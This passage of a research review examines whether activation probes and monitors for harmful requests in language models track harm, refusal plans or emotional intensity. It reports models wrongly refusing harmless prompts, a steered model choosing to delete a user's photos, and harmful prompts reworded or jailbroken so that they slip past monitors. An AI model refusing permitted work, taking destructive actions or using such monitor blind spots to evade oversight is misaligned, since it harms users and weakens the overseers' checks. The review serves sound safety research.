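Zhao and colleagues also tested the two signals by changing them. They subtracted *μ*⁻ from *μ*⁺ at the instruction token to get a harm direction, and used the same kind of subtraction at the template token to get a refusal direction. Adding either direction to the activations made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harm direction and all of them with the refusal direction. Because both directions caused refusals, the refusal rate couldn't be used to distinguish them.

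To separate the model's judgment of harm from its plan to refuse, the researchers asked it after each instruction whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A stronger judgment of harm should therefore make the model answer "Certainly", while a push towards refusal should make it answer "No".

Adding the harm direction to harmless instructions changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful instructions produced "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless instructions mostly left answers at "No", and subtracting it from harmful instructions did not produce "No". A plan to refuse can't easily explain the harm direction's effects.

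The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. The researchers added the harm direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to all the tokens, including the formatting, because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. Adding it near the end of the prompt may push the model directly towards words like "No", which would hide any change in its judgment. The experiment is good evidence that the harm direction is more than a refusal direction, but weak evidence that the refusal direction carries no information about harm.

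The angle between the harm and refusal directions is only weak evidence that the model represents the two separately. In Llama 2 the directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. But Llorente-Saguer's two directions were also far apart, at about 73°, even though both were fitted to detect harm.

The harm direction also seems to encode the topic of a request, since it varies more across categories of harm than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89.

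### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the instruction-token score into a monitor called Latent Guard. It averages *s* over all layers and flags a prompt if the result is positive. The reference averages come from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 on prompts that each model had handled wrongly. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and the harmful ones from SORRY-Bench, a broad collection of requests that models should refuse.

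| Model | Refused harmless prompts passed: Latent Guard | Llama Guard 3 | Answered harmful prompts caught: Latent Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 84% | 94% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2 7B | 92% | 50% | 55% | 59% |

The score also barely changed when the researchers fine-tuned a model on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests.

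Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught about a third of the unsafe messages, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47% and raised fewer false alarms. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 20–51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of harmful examples from the same dataset to the reference prompts, such as 50 sexual texts, raised this to 83–95%. Detection evidently depends heavily on the choice of reference prompts, as it did for the probes in earlier tests.

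### Prompts on which two models disagree

Mishra and colleagues tested the separation on 15 chat models from four developers. They treat a monitor's score as a mixture:

score = *a* × judgment of the request + *b* × plan to refuse + noise

Detection results can't reveal *a* and *b*, because both parts are usually high on harmful prompts. A correlation with refusal among harmful prompts doesn't reveal them either, because some requests look worse than others and models generally refuse those more often. At the instruction token, Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.71 for separating harmful prompts that a model refused from those it answered, but a word-based classifier trained on the same 200 prompts reached 0.62 without access to the model. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, argues that explicit wording drives both the harm signal and the refusal.

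To remove this shared influence, Mishra and colleagues compared two models, A and B, on prompts that only one of them refused. Let *π*(A) be the AUROC with which A's score ranks the prompts refused by A above those refused by B, and let *π*(B) be the AUROC with which B's score does the reverse. The disagreement statistic is

Π = *π*(A) + *π*(B) − 1

If a score depends only on the prompt, as a text classifier's does, each prompt gets the same score for A and B. Each pair consists of one prompt that only A refused and one that only B refused. If A's prompt scores higher, the pair counts as a success in *π*(A) and a failure in *π*(B). If B's prompt scores higher, the reverse is true, and a tie counts as half a success in each. Every pair therefore adds one success across the two measures, so *π*(A) and *π*(B) sum to 1 and Π is 0, even if one model refuses far more often than the other.

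The next table gives an invented example, in which a refusal plan adds 4 points to a model's score for any prompt it refuses.

| Prompt | Refused by | Shared score | A's score with plan | B's score with plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | A | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | B | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 2 | 6 |

With the shared score, A's prompts outrank B's in three of four pairs, so *π*(A) is 0.75, *π*(B) is 0.25 and Π is 0. Adding the plan raises *π*(A) to 1 and both *π*(B) and Π to 0.75.

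Mishra and colleagues applied the statistic to 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts. Their reference for a plan to refuse was the probability that a model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word, which had a Π of 0.45. This value was well below 1, partly because they labelled refusals by searching the whole reply for set phrases, which is unreliable on disputed prompts. Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the instruction token (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06) and 0.23 at the template token (0.19 to 0.25). The formula and reference prompts were the same in both cases.

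These results support Zhao and colleagues' separation without relying on incoherent replies. But Π would not capture any part of the refusal plan that all the models shared. Every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts, so no two models had the same plan, but their plans may overlap.

The instruction-token score was also somewhat related to refusal. Mishra and colleagues compared harmless prompts that the same number of other models had refused. In six of the 15 models, the score still tended to be higher on the prompts that the model itself refused.

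At the template token, refusal's contribution to the score grows gradually across the layers. Π was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of layers and between 0.23 and 0.26 in the last 30%. *HARC* (2026) similarly finds that the harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers.

### Detection at the same false-alarm rate

A harm signal that is independent of refusal could catch harmful requests that the model would wrongly answer. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 2,248 prompts, reworded to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. The 1,712 harmful prompts included requests with slang or misspellings, requests with a legitimate-sounding justification, and jailbreaks. The 536 harmless prompts were 300 ordinary requests written in jailbreak style and 236 Alpaca instructions with one or two words changed to violent or criminal ones. On ordinary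 held-out prompts, all the activation-based monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998, so they could not be ranked on those prompts.

A model's refusals also work as a detector of harmful prompts. The median model refused 32% of the harmful reworded prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused.

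| Detector | Training prompts per class | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 100 | 23% |
| Word-based classifier | 2,000 | 24% |
| Linear probe, instruction token | 2,000 | 32% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 2,000 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 40% |
| Latent Guard, template token | 100 | 44% |

The sentence-embedding classifier is a logistic regression on numbers that a separate, smaller network computes from the text. With the same training prompts, it did about as well as the linear probe, so the probe's access to the chat model gave it no overall advantage. The probe was clearly better only on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher.

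At the instruction token, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and more in none. At the template token, it caught more in 12 models and fewer in none. The median gain per model was 7.4 percentage points, smaller than the difference between the medians in the table. The thresholds depend on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model, so results for individual models are noisy.

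The choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion. When Mishra and colleagues set it using ordinary harmless prompts instead, the larger linear probe flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the models had answered, but also 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. On its own, the first result resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that a harm signal can survive a jailbreak.

### Why the template token catches more

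Catching more harmful prompts than the model refuses doesn't require a separate judgment of harm. A refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, while a score for the refusal plan can also be high when the model nearly refuses. The gain over the refusals is

gain = (share answered × share of those flagged) − (share refused × share of those missed)

With the median values for the template token, this is about 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06 = 0.10. Any gain must come from harmful prompts that count as answered, so what the models wrote in response to those prompts matters.

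The search for refusal phrases missed many refusals. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised help, or refused in different words. Some of the gain therefore comes from labelling errors.

Directions designed to detect refusal did just as well. Four of them caught 40% to 45% of harmful prompts at the template token, and Latent Guard caught only 0.3 percentage points more than one of them on the same prompts. More training on harm labels made the linear probe worse at this position. With 100 examples per class, it caught 8.2 points more harmful prompts than the refusals did and had a Π of 0.25. With 2,000, it caught 2.5 points fewer and had a Π of 0.12. More examples should help a probe that detects a judgment of harm, but they can make a probe track the refusal plan less closely.

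Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern across 38 readers, which are combinations of scoring method, training set and token position. All the readers with a Π of at least 0.25 outperformed the model's refusals, by 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less had median gains of at most 3 points. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. The readers share much of their data, so they are not 38 independent tests.

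The instruction token and the template token gave different results on a harmless prompt asking for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered the prompt, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the template token.

This is strong evidence that the template-token score mostly reflects the model's plan to refuse, but some of the gain may still come from a judgment of harm that the model doesn't act on. The researchers read the openings of 12 replies to prompts that the score had flagged but the phrase search had counted as answered, and in three or four the model complied outright. The audit of 135 replies did not focus on flagged prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the model complies with them. Labels based on a judge's reading of every full reply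 would give a better answer.

### Alarming words and jailbreak style

The instruction-token probes did much better when Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only the 236 harmless prompts with alarming words. The linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. Llama Guard 3 and a small neural network trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples each gained only 3 points. The probe's Π was low (0.09), so its gain probably did not come from detecting the model's plan to refuse.

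However, the probe's false alarms had shifted from prompts with alarming words to prompts in jailbreak style. The same threshold flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the models refused about 4% of them. When the researchers set the threshold on those prompts instead, the probe caught 8 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts than the models' refusals did.

Its training data may explain this. Most of the harmless training examples came from benchmarks for excessive refusal, so the probe could learn that alarming words often appear in harmless prompts. None came from WildJailbreak, the source of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. The sentence-embedding classifiers trained on the same examples but did not learn to discount alarming words, so the activations did give the probe useful information. But training on one kind of benign look-alike did not prevent errors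 on another.

### From recognising harm to refusing

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the step between recognising harm and refusing. They compared 18 base models with the chat versions trained from them. To measure recognition, they trained probes on what each attention part adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into scores *z* for possible next words and computed

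refusal evidence = log Σ exp(*z* of refusal words) − log Σ exp(*z* of compliance words)

The change in this quantity when an MLP adds its output is that MLP's contribution to refusal.

The probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and chat training did not consistently improve them. But the MLPs' contribution to refusal on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, rose in all 18 pairs. Tsatsos's probes also worked on base models. A trained habit of refusing can't explain why probes work on base models, although wording and topic still could.

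Weng and colleagues then copied attention outputs from harmful prompts into the processing of matched harmless ones. Gemma 4 12B's refusals rose from 14 to 58 out of 100 harmless prompts, and restoring the original MLP outputs in a few later layers reduced them to 16. Qwen3 8B's refusals rose from 11 to 39 and fell to 14 with the same restoration. Qwen3.5 9B's refusals stayed at 29 after the copying. So in some models, information from attention affects refusal largely through later MLPs.

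In the XSTest results, safe prompts that the models refused scored higher on both recognition and refusal than safe prompts that they answered. The refused prompts still had lower recognition scores than AdvBench prompts. This complicates the idea that models refuse harmless requests while recognising that they are harmless, and it seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless prompts look harmless at the instruction token.

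Weng and colleagues took their recognition score from the template token, where the refusal plan is strong, so the score may partly reflect that plan. The comparisons also differ. A refused prompt can be closer to harmless prompts than to harmful ones and still look more harmful than most harmless prompts. Mishra and colleagues found a small difference of this kind at the instruction token, where Latent Guard tended to rank refused harmless prompts above answered ones (median AUROC 0.62).

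The internal signal for refusing harmless requests may also differ from the one for refusing harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks involving disturbing text, such as translating a dangerous question into French. In the middle layers, activations on tasks the model wrongly refused lay close to activations on examples of the same task that it answered. The direction from answered to wrongly refused tasks had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. A signal for refusing harmful requests could therefore stay low on some harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, and a researcher who tested it only on such requests could mistake it for a harm signal.

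## Separating harm from emotional intensity

A signal that doesn't depend on whether the model is going to refuse may still respond to how disturbing a prompt is. Like feature A in the earlier two-by-two example, it would then separate violent requests from ordinary instructions well, but miss a calmly worded fraud request and flag a frightened person's request for help.

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Grief and rage are both unpleasant, but rage has higher arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) notes that people tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant text as more arousing than neutral text. Harmful texts are mostly unpleasant, so they will usually be more arousing than neutral texts too, and comparing them with neutral texts can't separate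 the effects of harm, unpleasantness and arousal.

Researchers have used four other comparisons, and the table gives an invented example of each.

| Comparison text | What it shares with a harmful text | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A runner wins her first marathon | strong emotion | anything unpleasant |
| A lathe cuts brass, in close detail | vivid description | anyone with something to lose |
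| A hiker walks on a broken foot that has gone numb | injury | pain |
| A patient takes a safe dose instead of an overdose | nearly every word | danger |

Most experiments with these controls concern hostility towards the model or descriptions of suffering, and few concern requests for harmful help. Researchers could reuse the designs for harmful requests, but the results may not carry over, because a request can be very harmful without describing any suffering.

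### Valence and arousal in activations

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotional dimensions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This removes whatever all the stories share, including any general signal that something emotional is happening, but leaves differences in arousal between emotions.

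The researchers then found the directions along which the 171 vectors vary most. The first accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated with human ratings of valence at *r* = 0.81. The second accounted for 15% and correlated with ratings of arousal at *r* = 0.66. Both correlations use only the 45 emotions that had ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since simple word statistics might produce a similar result. Still, a direction built from frightening or violent text will probably contain some arousal unless the researcher removes it.

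Sun and colleagues found the same two dimensions, valence and arousal, in three smaller models. Arousal was harder to read from single words, with a correlation of 0.23 with human ratings, compared with 0.71 for valence. When they shifted the models' activations along the arousal direction, lower arousal led to more refusals and higher arousal to fewer, the opposite of what would happen if models refused prompts for being intense. The researchers suggest that typical refusal words, such as "sorry", differ in arousal from typical compliance words, such as "sure", so the shift changes how likely the models are to write them. If so, the result is little evidence of how a model judges a prompt, but it does show that arousal and refusal are linked.

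### Pain compared with fear, anger and joy

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tried to find a direction for pain that doesn't simply track unpleasantness or intensity. They use "pain" broadly, for five categories of sentence:

- physical pain
- psychological pain, such as grief
- social pain, such as humiliation
- moral injury, in which someone has to act against their own values
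- cognitive pain, such as long confusion or repeated failure

Five control categories each share a property with pain. They cover fear of a threat that hasn't caused harm, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad states of the world (such as decay or taxes), bodily sensations that don't hurt (such as the weight of a blanket), and neutral statements. The ten categories contain 200 sentences in total. One version uses natural language, and another uses a rigid template in which only one or two key words change. The researchers added "I feel:" to each sentence and read the activation at the colon.

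The researchers started from the mean-difference direction *v* between the pain and control sentences. They then found the main directions of variation among the control sentences, *u*₁ to *uₖ*, taking enough of them to explain 50% of the variance, and removed them from *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − Σ (*uᵢ* · *v*) *uᵢ*

Finally, they scaled *v*′ to length 1. Suppose the control sentences vary mainly in intensity, since those about threats are more intense than those about blankets. If *v* consists of 3 units of intensity and 2 units of pain, in perpendicular directions, removing the intensity direction leaves only the 2 units of pain before scaling. This method works only for properties that vary a lot among the controls, and it also removes any part of the pain signal that lies along the same directions. Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned their emotion vectors in the same way but took the directions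 from emotionally neutral transcripts. Intensity presumably varies little in such transcripts, so their version would be less likely to remove it.

Tagliabue and colleagues applied the method to 25 models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The AUROC for separating pain from control sentences was 0.93 to 1.00 for the natural sentences and 0.87 to 0.98 for the templates. On sentences not used in the fitting, it was 0.91 to 1.00 for the natural sentences and 0.85 to 0.94 for the templates. Base models did about as well as models trained to follow instructions.

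These figures pool five kinds of control, so a failure on one kind might not show. If the categories are equally large, the pooled AUROC is the average of five separate AUROCs. The median held-out value for natural sentences was 0.98, so the five add up to 4.9. The four AUROCs against the other controls can't total more than 4, so the AUROC against fear alone must be at least 0.90 in the median model. In the weakest model, with a pooled value of 0.91, it could be as low as 0.55.

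Some of the separation comes from vocabulary. Tagliabue and colleagues built the same kind of direction from four sets of word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. With each sentence represented by the average of its words' embeddings, these directions reached held-out AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 on the natural sentences.

The researchers also tested the finished direction on 200 sentences about intense positive experiences. It separated pain from these sentences in every model, so it doesn't measure arousal alone. The fear and anger sentences, which are both unpleasant and arousing, make a pure valence signal unlikely and also count against a signal for unpleasantness and arousal combined. But the researchers don't report intensity ratings for the sentences. If the pain sentences are more intense than the joyful or frightening ones, intensity could still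 explain part of the difference.

The angles between directions are weaker evidence than they look that pain is distinct from other unpleasant states. For natural sentences, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the negative emotion direction. But the researchers had built the pain direction by subtracting an average that included frightened and angry sentences, which removed much of what pain shares with other unpleasant states. When they built all the directions by comparison with neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77, so the shared component is large. The closest control was a separate set of 100 sad sentences without pain or injury, whose direction had a similarity of 0.38 with the pain direction.

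When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the activations, all 25 models expressed distress and worthlessness in response to neutral prompts. With the same steering, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B chose in 75% of trials to delete a user's photos rather than press a switch that did nothing. It made that choice in 0% of trials without steering, 13% with random directions and 59% with the sadness direction.

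### Injuries that don't hurt

Another 100 sentences describe injuries but state that the person feels no pain. In every model, these sentences scored below the pain sentences but above all the other controls.

Tagliabue and colleagues report scores in standard deviations from the mean of a reference set with equal numbers of pain and control sentences. Pain sentences averaged about +0.7 to +0.9, depending on the model, so the controls must have averaged about −0.7 to −0.9. The numb sentences averaged −0.4 to +0.3, roughly a quarter to two thirds of the way from the controls to pain.

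This comparison may still understate how high numb sentences score, because their figures average first-person and third-person versions, while those for pain come only from first-person sentences. The figures for joy and sadness also average the two versions. Third-person pain sentences averaged just −0.07 across the models, compared with +0.84 for first-person ones. Averaging the two would give about +0.39, only slightly above the highest figure for numbness. Some of the gap between pain and numbness may therefore come from grammatical person.

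Tagliabue and colleagues treat injury as a minor confound. They suggest that the model may not have fully processed the statement that the person feels nothing, because it has only just appeared. When they averaged activations over the whole sentence instead of reading the last token, the numb sentences moved closer to the other controls. This is an odd test of their explanation, because the average includes tokens before the statement of numbness, whose activations can't reflect it.

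Some independent evidence supports the idea that negation takes time to have an effect. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they felt an emotion with users who said they did not. At the emotion word, the early layers responded similarly to both versions, but by the late layers the response to the negated version had fallen to nearly zero. Still, the models in the pain study kept a strong association with pain at the end of the numb sentences, where "pain" was about 50 times more likely to be the next word than after ordinary control sentences.

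The numb sentences could score higher than the other controls because of the injury, because they bring the word "pain" to mind, or because injuries are dramatic. Sentences about equally dramatic events without an injury, such as a car narrowly missing a pedestrian, would help separate these explanations. A high score on the numb sentences counts against calling the direction a pain signal, but not against calling it a harm signal, since a broken foot is harmful whether or not it hurts.

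### Harm to the model and suffering of the user

If the pain direction measured emotional intensity, a user's account of a medical emergency or a death should produce a high score. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with 420 short conversations in 21 categories. In eleven categories, the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it or denying what it has just said. In five, the user is suffering, and the other five are controls, such as casual chat. The researchers measured the activations just before the model replied.

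| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm directed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral controls | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

Harm to the model scored above user suffering on the pain direction in all 25 models. Messages from users in physical pain, for instance from a kidney stone, had the lowest average score of all 21 categories (−1.43), below casual chat. This is hard to reconcile with the direction simply tracking emotional intensity. It also means the direction would be a very poor detector of users in pain, even though it was built from descriptions of pain.

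The token position may explain the low pain scores for suffering users. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion scores just before a reply predicted the emotion in the reply (*r* = 0.87) better than scores at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59). They also found separate representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, regardless of which one was the assistant. A low pain score before a reply to a suffering user may therefore reflect the calm, caring tone of the upcoming reply. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke the hostile lines and the user was about to reply, the average score for harm was still +0.46. Low scores for suffering users therefore don't show that the direction is unaffected by intensity elsewhere in a text.

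The conversations also differ in content, which two further tests address. In one, the user praises, comforts or validates the model. These messages scored −0.03 on average, compared with −0.35 for the neutral controls and +0.43 for harmful messages. Being addressed directly might therefore account for about 40% of the rise from neutral to harmful messages.

The other test keeps nearly all the words and changes the target, so that "You're an idiot" becomes "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell from +0.58 to +0.12 for insults, from +0.70 to +0.19 for denials of personhood, and from +0.25 to −0.15 for rude criticism. The scores for fear and negative emotion fell by only 0.10 to 0.22. This is the study's closest control for intensity of wording, and the pain score lost about half of its rise above the neutral conversations. But a user who insults themselves may seem to be suffering, which lowers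 the pain score on its own.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) presented the same 20 insults and threats, word for word, in three framings, with the assistant, a coworker or the user as the target. He compared them with neutral requests framed in the same ways. At the late layers used to derive the pain direction, harm to the assistant scored well above the neutral requests in all three models, but lower than the same harm to the coworker or the user. When he rebuilt the direction at every layer, harm to the assistant scored highest in 15 of 64 layers of Qwen 2.5 32B, 6 of 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B and 3 of 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, mostly early and middle layers.

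Equally intense wording gets different scores depending on its target, so the direction isn't just a measure of strong language. It is less certain that the direction responds mainly to harm aimed at the model, because that result varies with the layer and the sentences used.

### Emotional situations without emotional words

The sentences in the pain study often use alarming words, so a probe could learn to detect those words instead of the situation. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) avoids such words by using 96 short vignettes that convey an emotion only through events. One conveys grief through a table set for two, with an untouched plate and an urn. The vignettes cover eight emotions in three kinds of situation each, and every vignette has a neutral counterpart on a similar topic.

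Probes trained to tell emotional vignettes from neutral ones reached AUROCs of 0.999 to 1.000 within the first 9% to 38% of the layers in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The models evidently computed something about the situation that doesn't depend on words such as "grief".

The emotional vignettes were also more vivid than the neutral ones, so the probe might have learned to detect vividness. Keeman checked this in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with 24 detailed narratives about subjects such as printing presses, watchmaking and tidal flats. They were similar to the emotional vignettes in length and sensory detail, but nobody in them had anything at stake. The probe gave them an average 0.04 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes, and classified none of them as emotional. The highest score was 0.34, for a description of a barren salt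 flat.

This rules out vividness as the only explanation, at least in that model. But the neutral vignettes cover the same topics less vividly, and the detailed narratives are vivid but leave out human relationships, so a probe that responded to vivid accounts of people would reject both sets. Adding vivid scenes between people in which nothing important happens would test for this.

The probe detects emotional events, whether good or bad, rather than harm, because its emotional class includes ecstasy and admiration as well as terror and grief. A signal for emotional significance is available early in the network, even in small models, so a probe meant to detect harm could rely on that signal instead if it were trained on disturbing requests and ordinary instructions.

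### An intensity gradient that awaits a test

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) expanded the collection to 192 emotional vignettes and 192 neutral ones, with more closely matched pairs than before. In one emotional vignette, a father discovers from bank papers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the same papers show that the fund has grown and that the brother had only co-signed the account. The two texts have 82 and 81 words and share the people, the objects and much of the phrasing.

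The collection also has 48 moderately intense vignettes and 48 vivid narratives without human stakes. The moderate ones lower the stakes, for instance by making a betrayal ambiguous or less serious. Keeman proposes using them to test whether a model's internal response grows with intensity, but he did not run that test. He only scored the texts with existing text-analysis tools. One tool, a language model trained to classify emotions in Reddit comments, put the average probability of emotional content at 0.439 for the intense vignettes, 0.287 for the moderate ones and 0.236 for the neutral ones.

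These averages aren't directly comparable, because the moderate vignettes cover only three of the six kinds of situation and have no neutral counterparts. One psychologist wrote all the texts and judged their intensity, and no one else rated them.

Even a well-measured gradient would not separate harm from intensity, because worse betrayals are also more upsetting. If a feature scores 1 on neutral vignettes, 3 on moderate ones and 5 on intense ones, the pattern could reflect either the severity of the harm or arousal. If scores rise in the same way for the positive vignettes, such as joyful scenes, the feature follows intensity. It may follow harm or unpleasantness if scores rise only for betrayals and injuries.

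### Changing the danger with one number

Another way to control for wording is to change only a single number in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message in which a user says they took a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and varied the dose from safe to dangerous. The scores on the researchers' emotion vectors changed with the dose.

They examined one variant in more detail. A user writes that they took Tylenol, feel great and are no longer in pain, and asks for help getting more. The stated dose is either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg, and the larger dose is life-threatening. At the digit that differs, the early layers showed no clear difference between the two prompts. In later layers, the "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose, and the difference was greatest just before the reply. Only the dose changes between the prompts, so neither alarming vocabulary nor the user's stated mood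 can explain the higher score.

This design rules out intense wording as the explanation more convincingly than the other designs do, but the situation is still more frightening at 8,000 mg. "Terrified" is an unpleasant, high-arousal emotion, so a higher score could reflect danger, arousal or both. The number could also affect the planned reply, which would be more urgent for an overdose. However, the difference also appeared within the user's message, before the model was about to reply.

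Applying the same design to a harm probe would show whether its score depends on the meaning of the whole prompt. Prompts that become more exciting without becoming dangerous would help separate danger from arousal. For example, the prize in a message about a lottery win could change from $10 to $10 million.

### Whether harmful-request probes have faced an equivalent test

No one appears to have tested probes for harmful requests on prompts in which harm and rated emotional intensity vary independently. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing (2025)* trained 55 probes for different kinds of harm and used ordinary Alpaca prompts as the safe examples. Its harmful prompts probably differ from Alpaca's in emotional intensity as well as harm. In one scam prompt, the highest-scoring passages tended to be manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords, which suggests that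 the probe found relevant text but doesn't show which property of that text it responded to.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on three safety datasets with only two labels, harmful and harmless. The F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, was 99% on WildJailbreak and 83% and 84% on the other two. The researchers acknowledge that real deployments may need finer-grained risk scores. Without graded labels, these results can't show whether a more harmful request scores higher than a less harmful one, let alone whether it does so when both are equally intense emotionally.

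Such a probe can wrongly flag emotional text that doesn't express the relevant harm. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes in four small models to recognise posts about self-harm. The AUROC was 0.70 to 0.82 on one collection of posts and 0.92 to 0.97 on another. On the first collection, most false alarms came from mental-health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. These posts share a serious subject and crisis vocabulary with real expressions of distress. They may also be similarly intense, but the researchers did not measure intensity, so it is unclear which similarity caused the errors.

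Some tests with benign look-alikes limit what emotional intensity can explain. In Schwarz's same-topic pairs, any intensity the two requests share affects both scores equally, so it can't explain why the simple probe usually ranked the harmful one higher. Shared intensity can help explain why the probe also flagged so many of the harmless requests. XSTest is less useful here because a question about killing a computer process contains an alarming word but isn't frightening.

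A direct test would need four kinds of request, with several people rating the intensity of each request. The researcher could use the plan for a fake charity as a calm harmful request and a plan to murder someone in a rage as an intense harmful one. A spreadsheet question would be calm and harmless. Sofroniew and colleagues provide a good example of an intense harmless request, in which a user says that someone is breaking into their home and their phone is about to die. A harm probe should score the charity plan above this plea for help, while an intensity probe would do the reverse. The difference in scores between calm harmful requests and intense harmless ones is therefore the most informative result, and existing tests rarely measure it.

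Matching requests on people's ratings of intensity isn't enough, because a calmly worded request can still produce a strong emotional signal inside the model. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked for ways to increase engagement with chance-based game mechanics among young, low-income players who spent heavily. The request used ordinary business language, but the "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning about who might be harmed. Sofroniew and colleagues picked the example from transcripts with especially high scores, so it doesn't show how common this is. But it does suggest that recognising harm may itself raise an internal signal for intense emotion. If so, removing all traces of intensity from a harm probe could also remove some of its response to harm.

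## What studies of single features have found

The earlier tests mostly used probes, which learn from labelled prompts. SAE features get their labels only afterwards, from the texts that activate them.

### How a feature gets its label

Templeton and colleagues ran two large collections of web text through Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature, they kept the texts on which it was strongest, along with random texts from lower ranges of strength. There are millions of features, so nobody can read all the texts, and a second language model usually writes each feature's label. To score a label, researchers commonly ask a model to use it to predict the feature's strength on further texts, then correlate the predictions with the real values.

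The texts that activate a feature most strongly don't show where it stops responding. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on bomb threats and at 4 on both news of bombings and advice on blasting rock. Someone who read only the top 20 texts would label it a bomb-threat feature, but a monitor with a threshold of 3 would also flag the news and the advice. Random samples of weaker texts help, but few of them will be close look-alikes of a threat.

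Templeton and colleagues checked weaker activations for four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 texts per feature matched the feature's label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reproduces the rating scale, which runs from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the whole text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the part that activates the feature). The texts with the strongest activations matched the labels very well. Texts with weaker activations matched less well, and the Golden Gate feature was slightly active on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

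Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for this. Weak activation may mean that the model is unsure whether the concept is present, or that the text is only related to it. The autoencoder may also have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong. They are not very worried, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Weak activations matter more for a monitor, which may need a low threshold to catch most harmful requests.

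For these specificity ratings, a rater judges whether a text fits the feature's label. If the label is "biological weapons", an article about a disarmament treaty fits it as well as a request for help with an attack, so both get a high rating. A high rating therefore doesn't establish specificity in the neuroscientists' sense. The four features were also chosen for their clear meanings and don't represent the rest.

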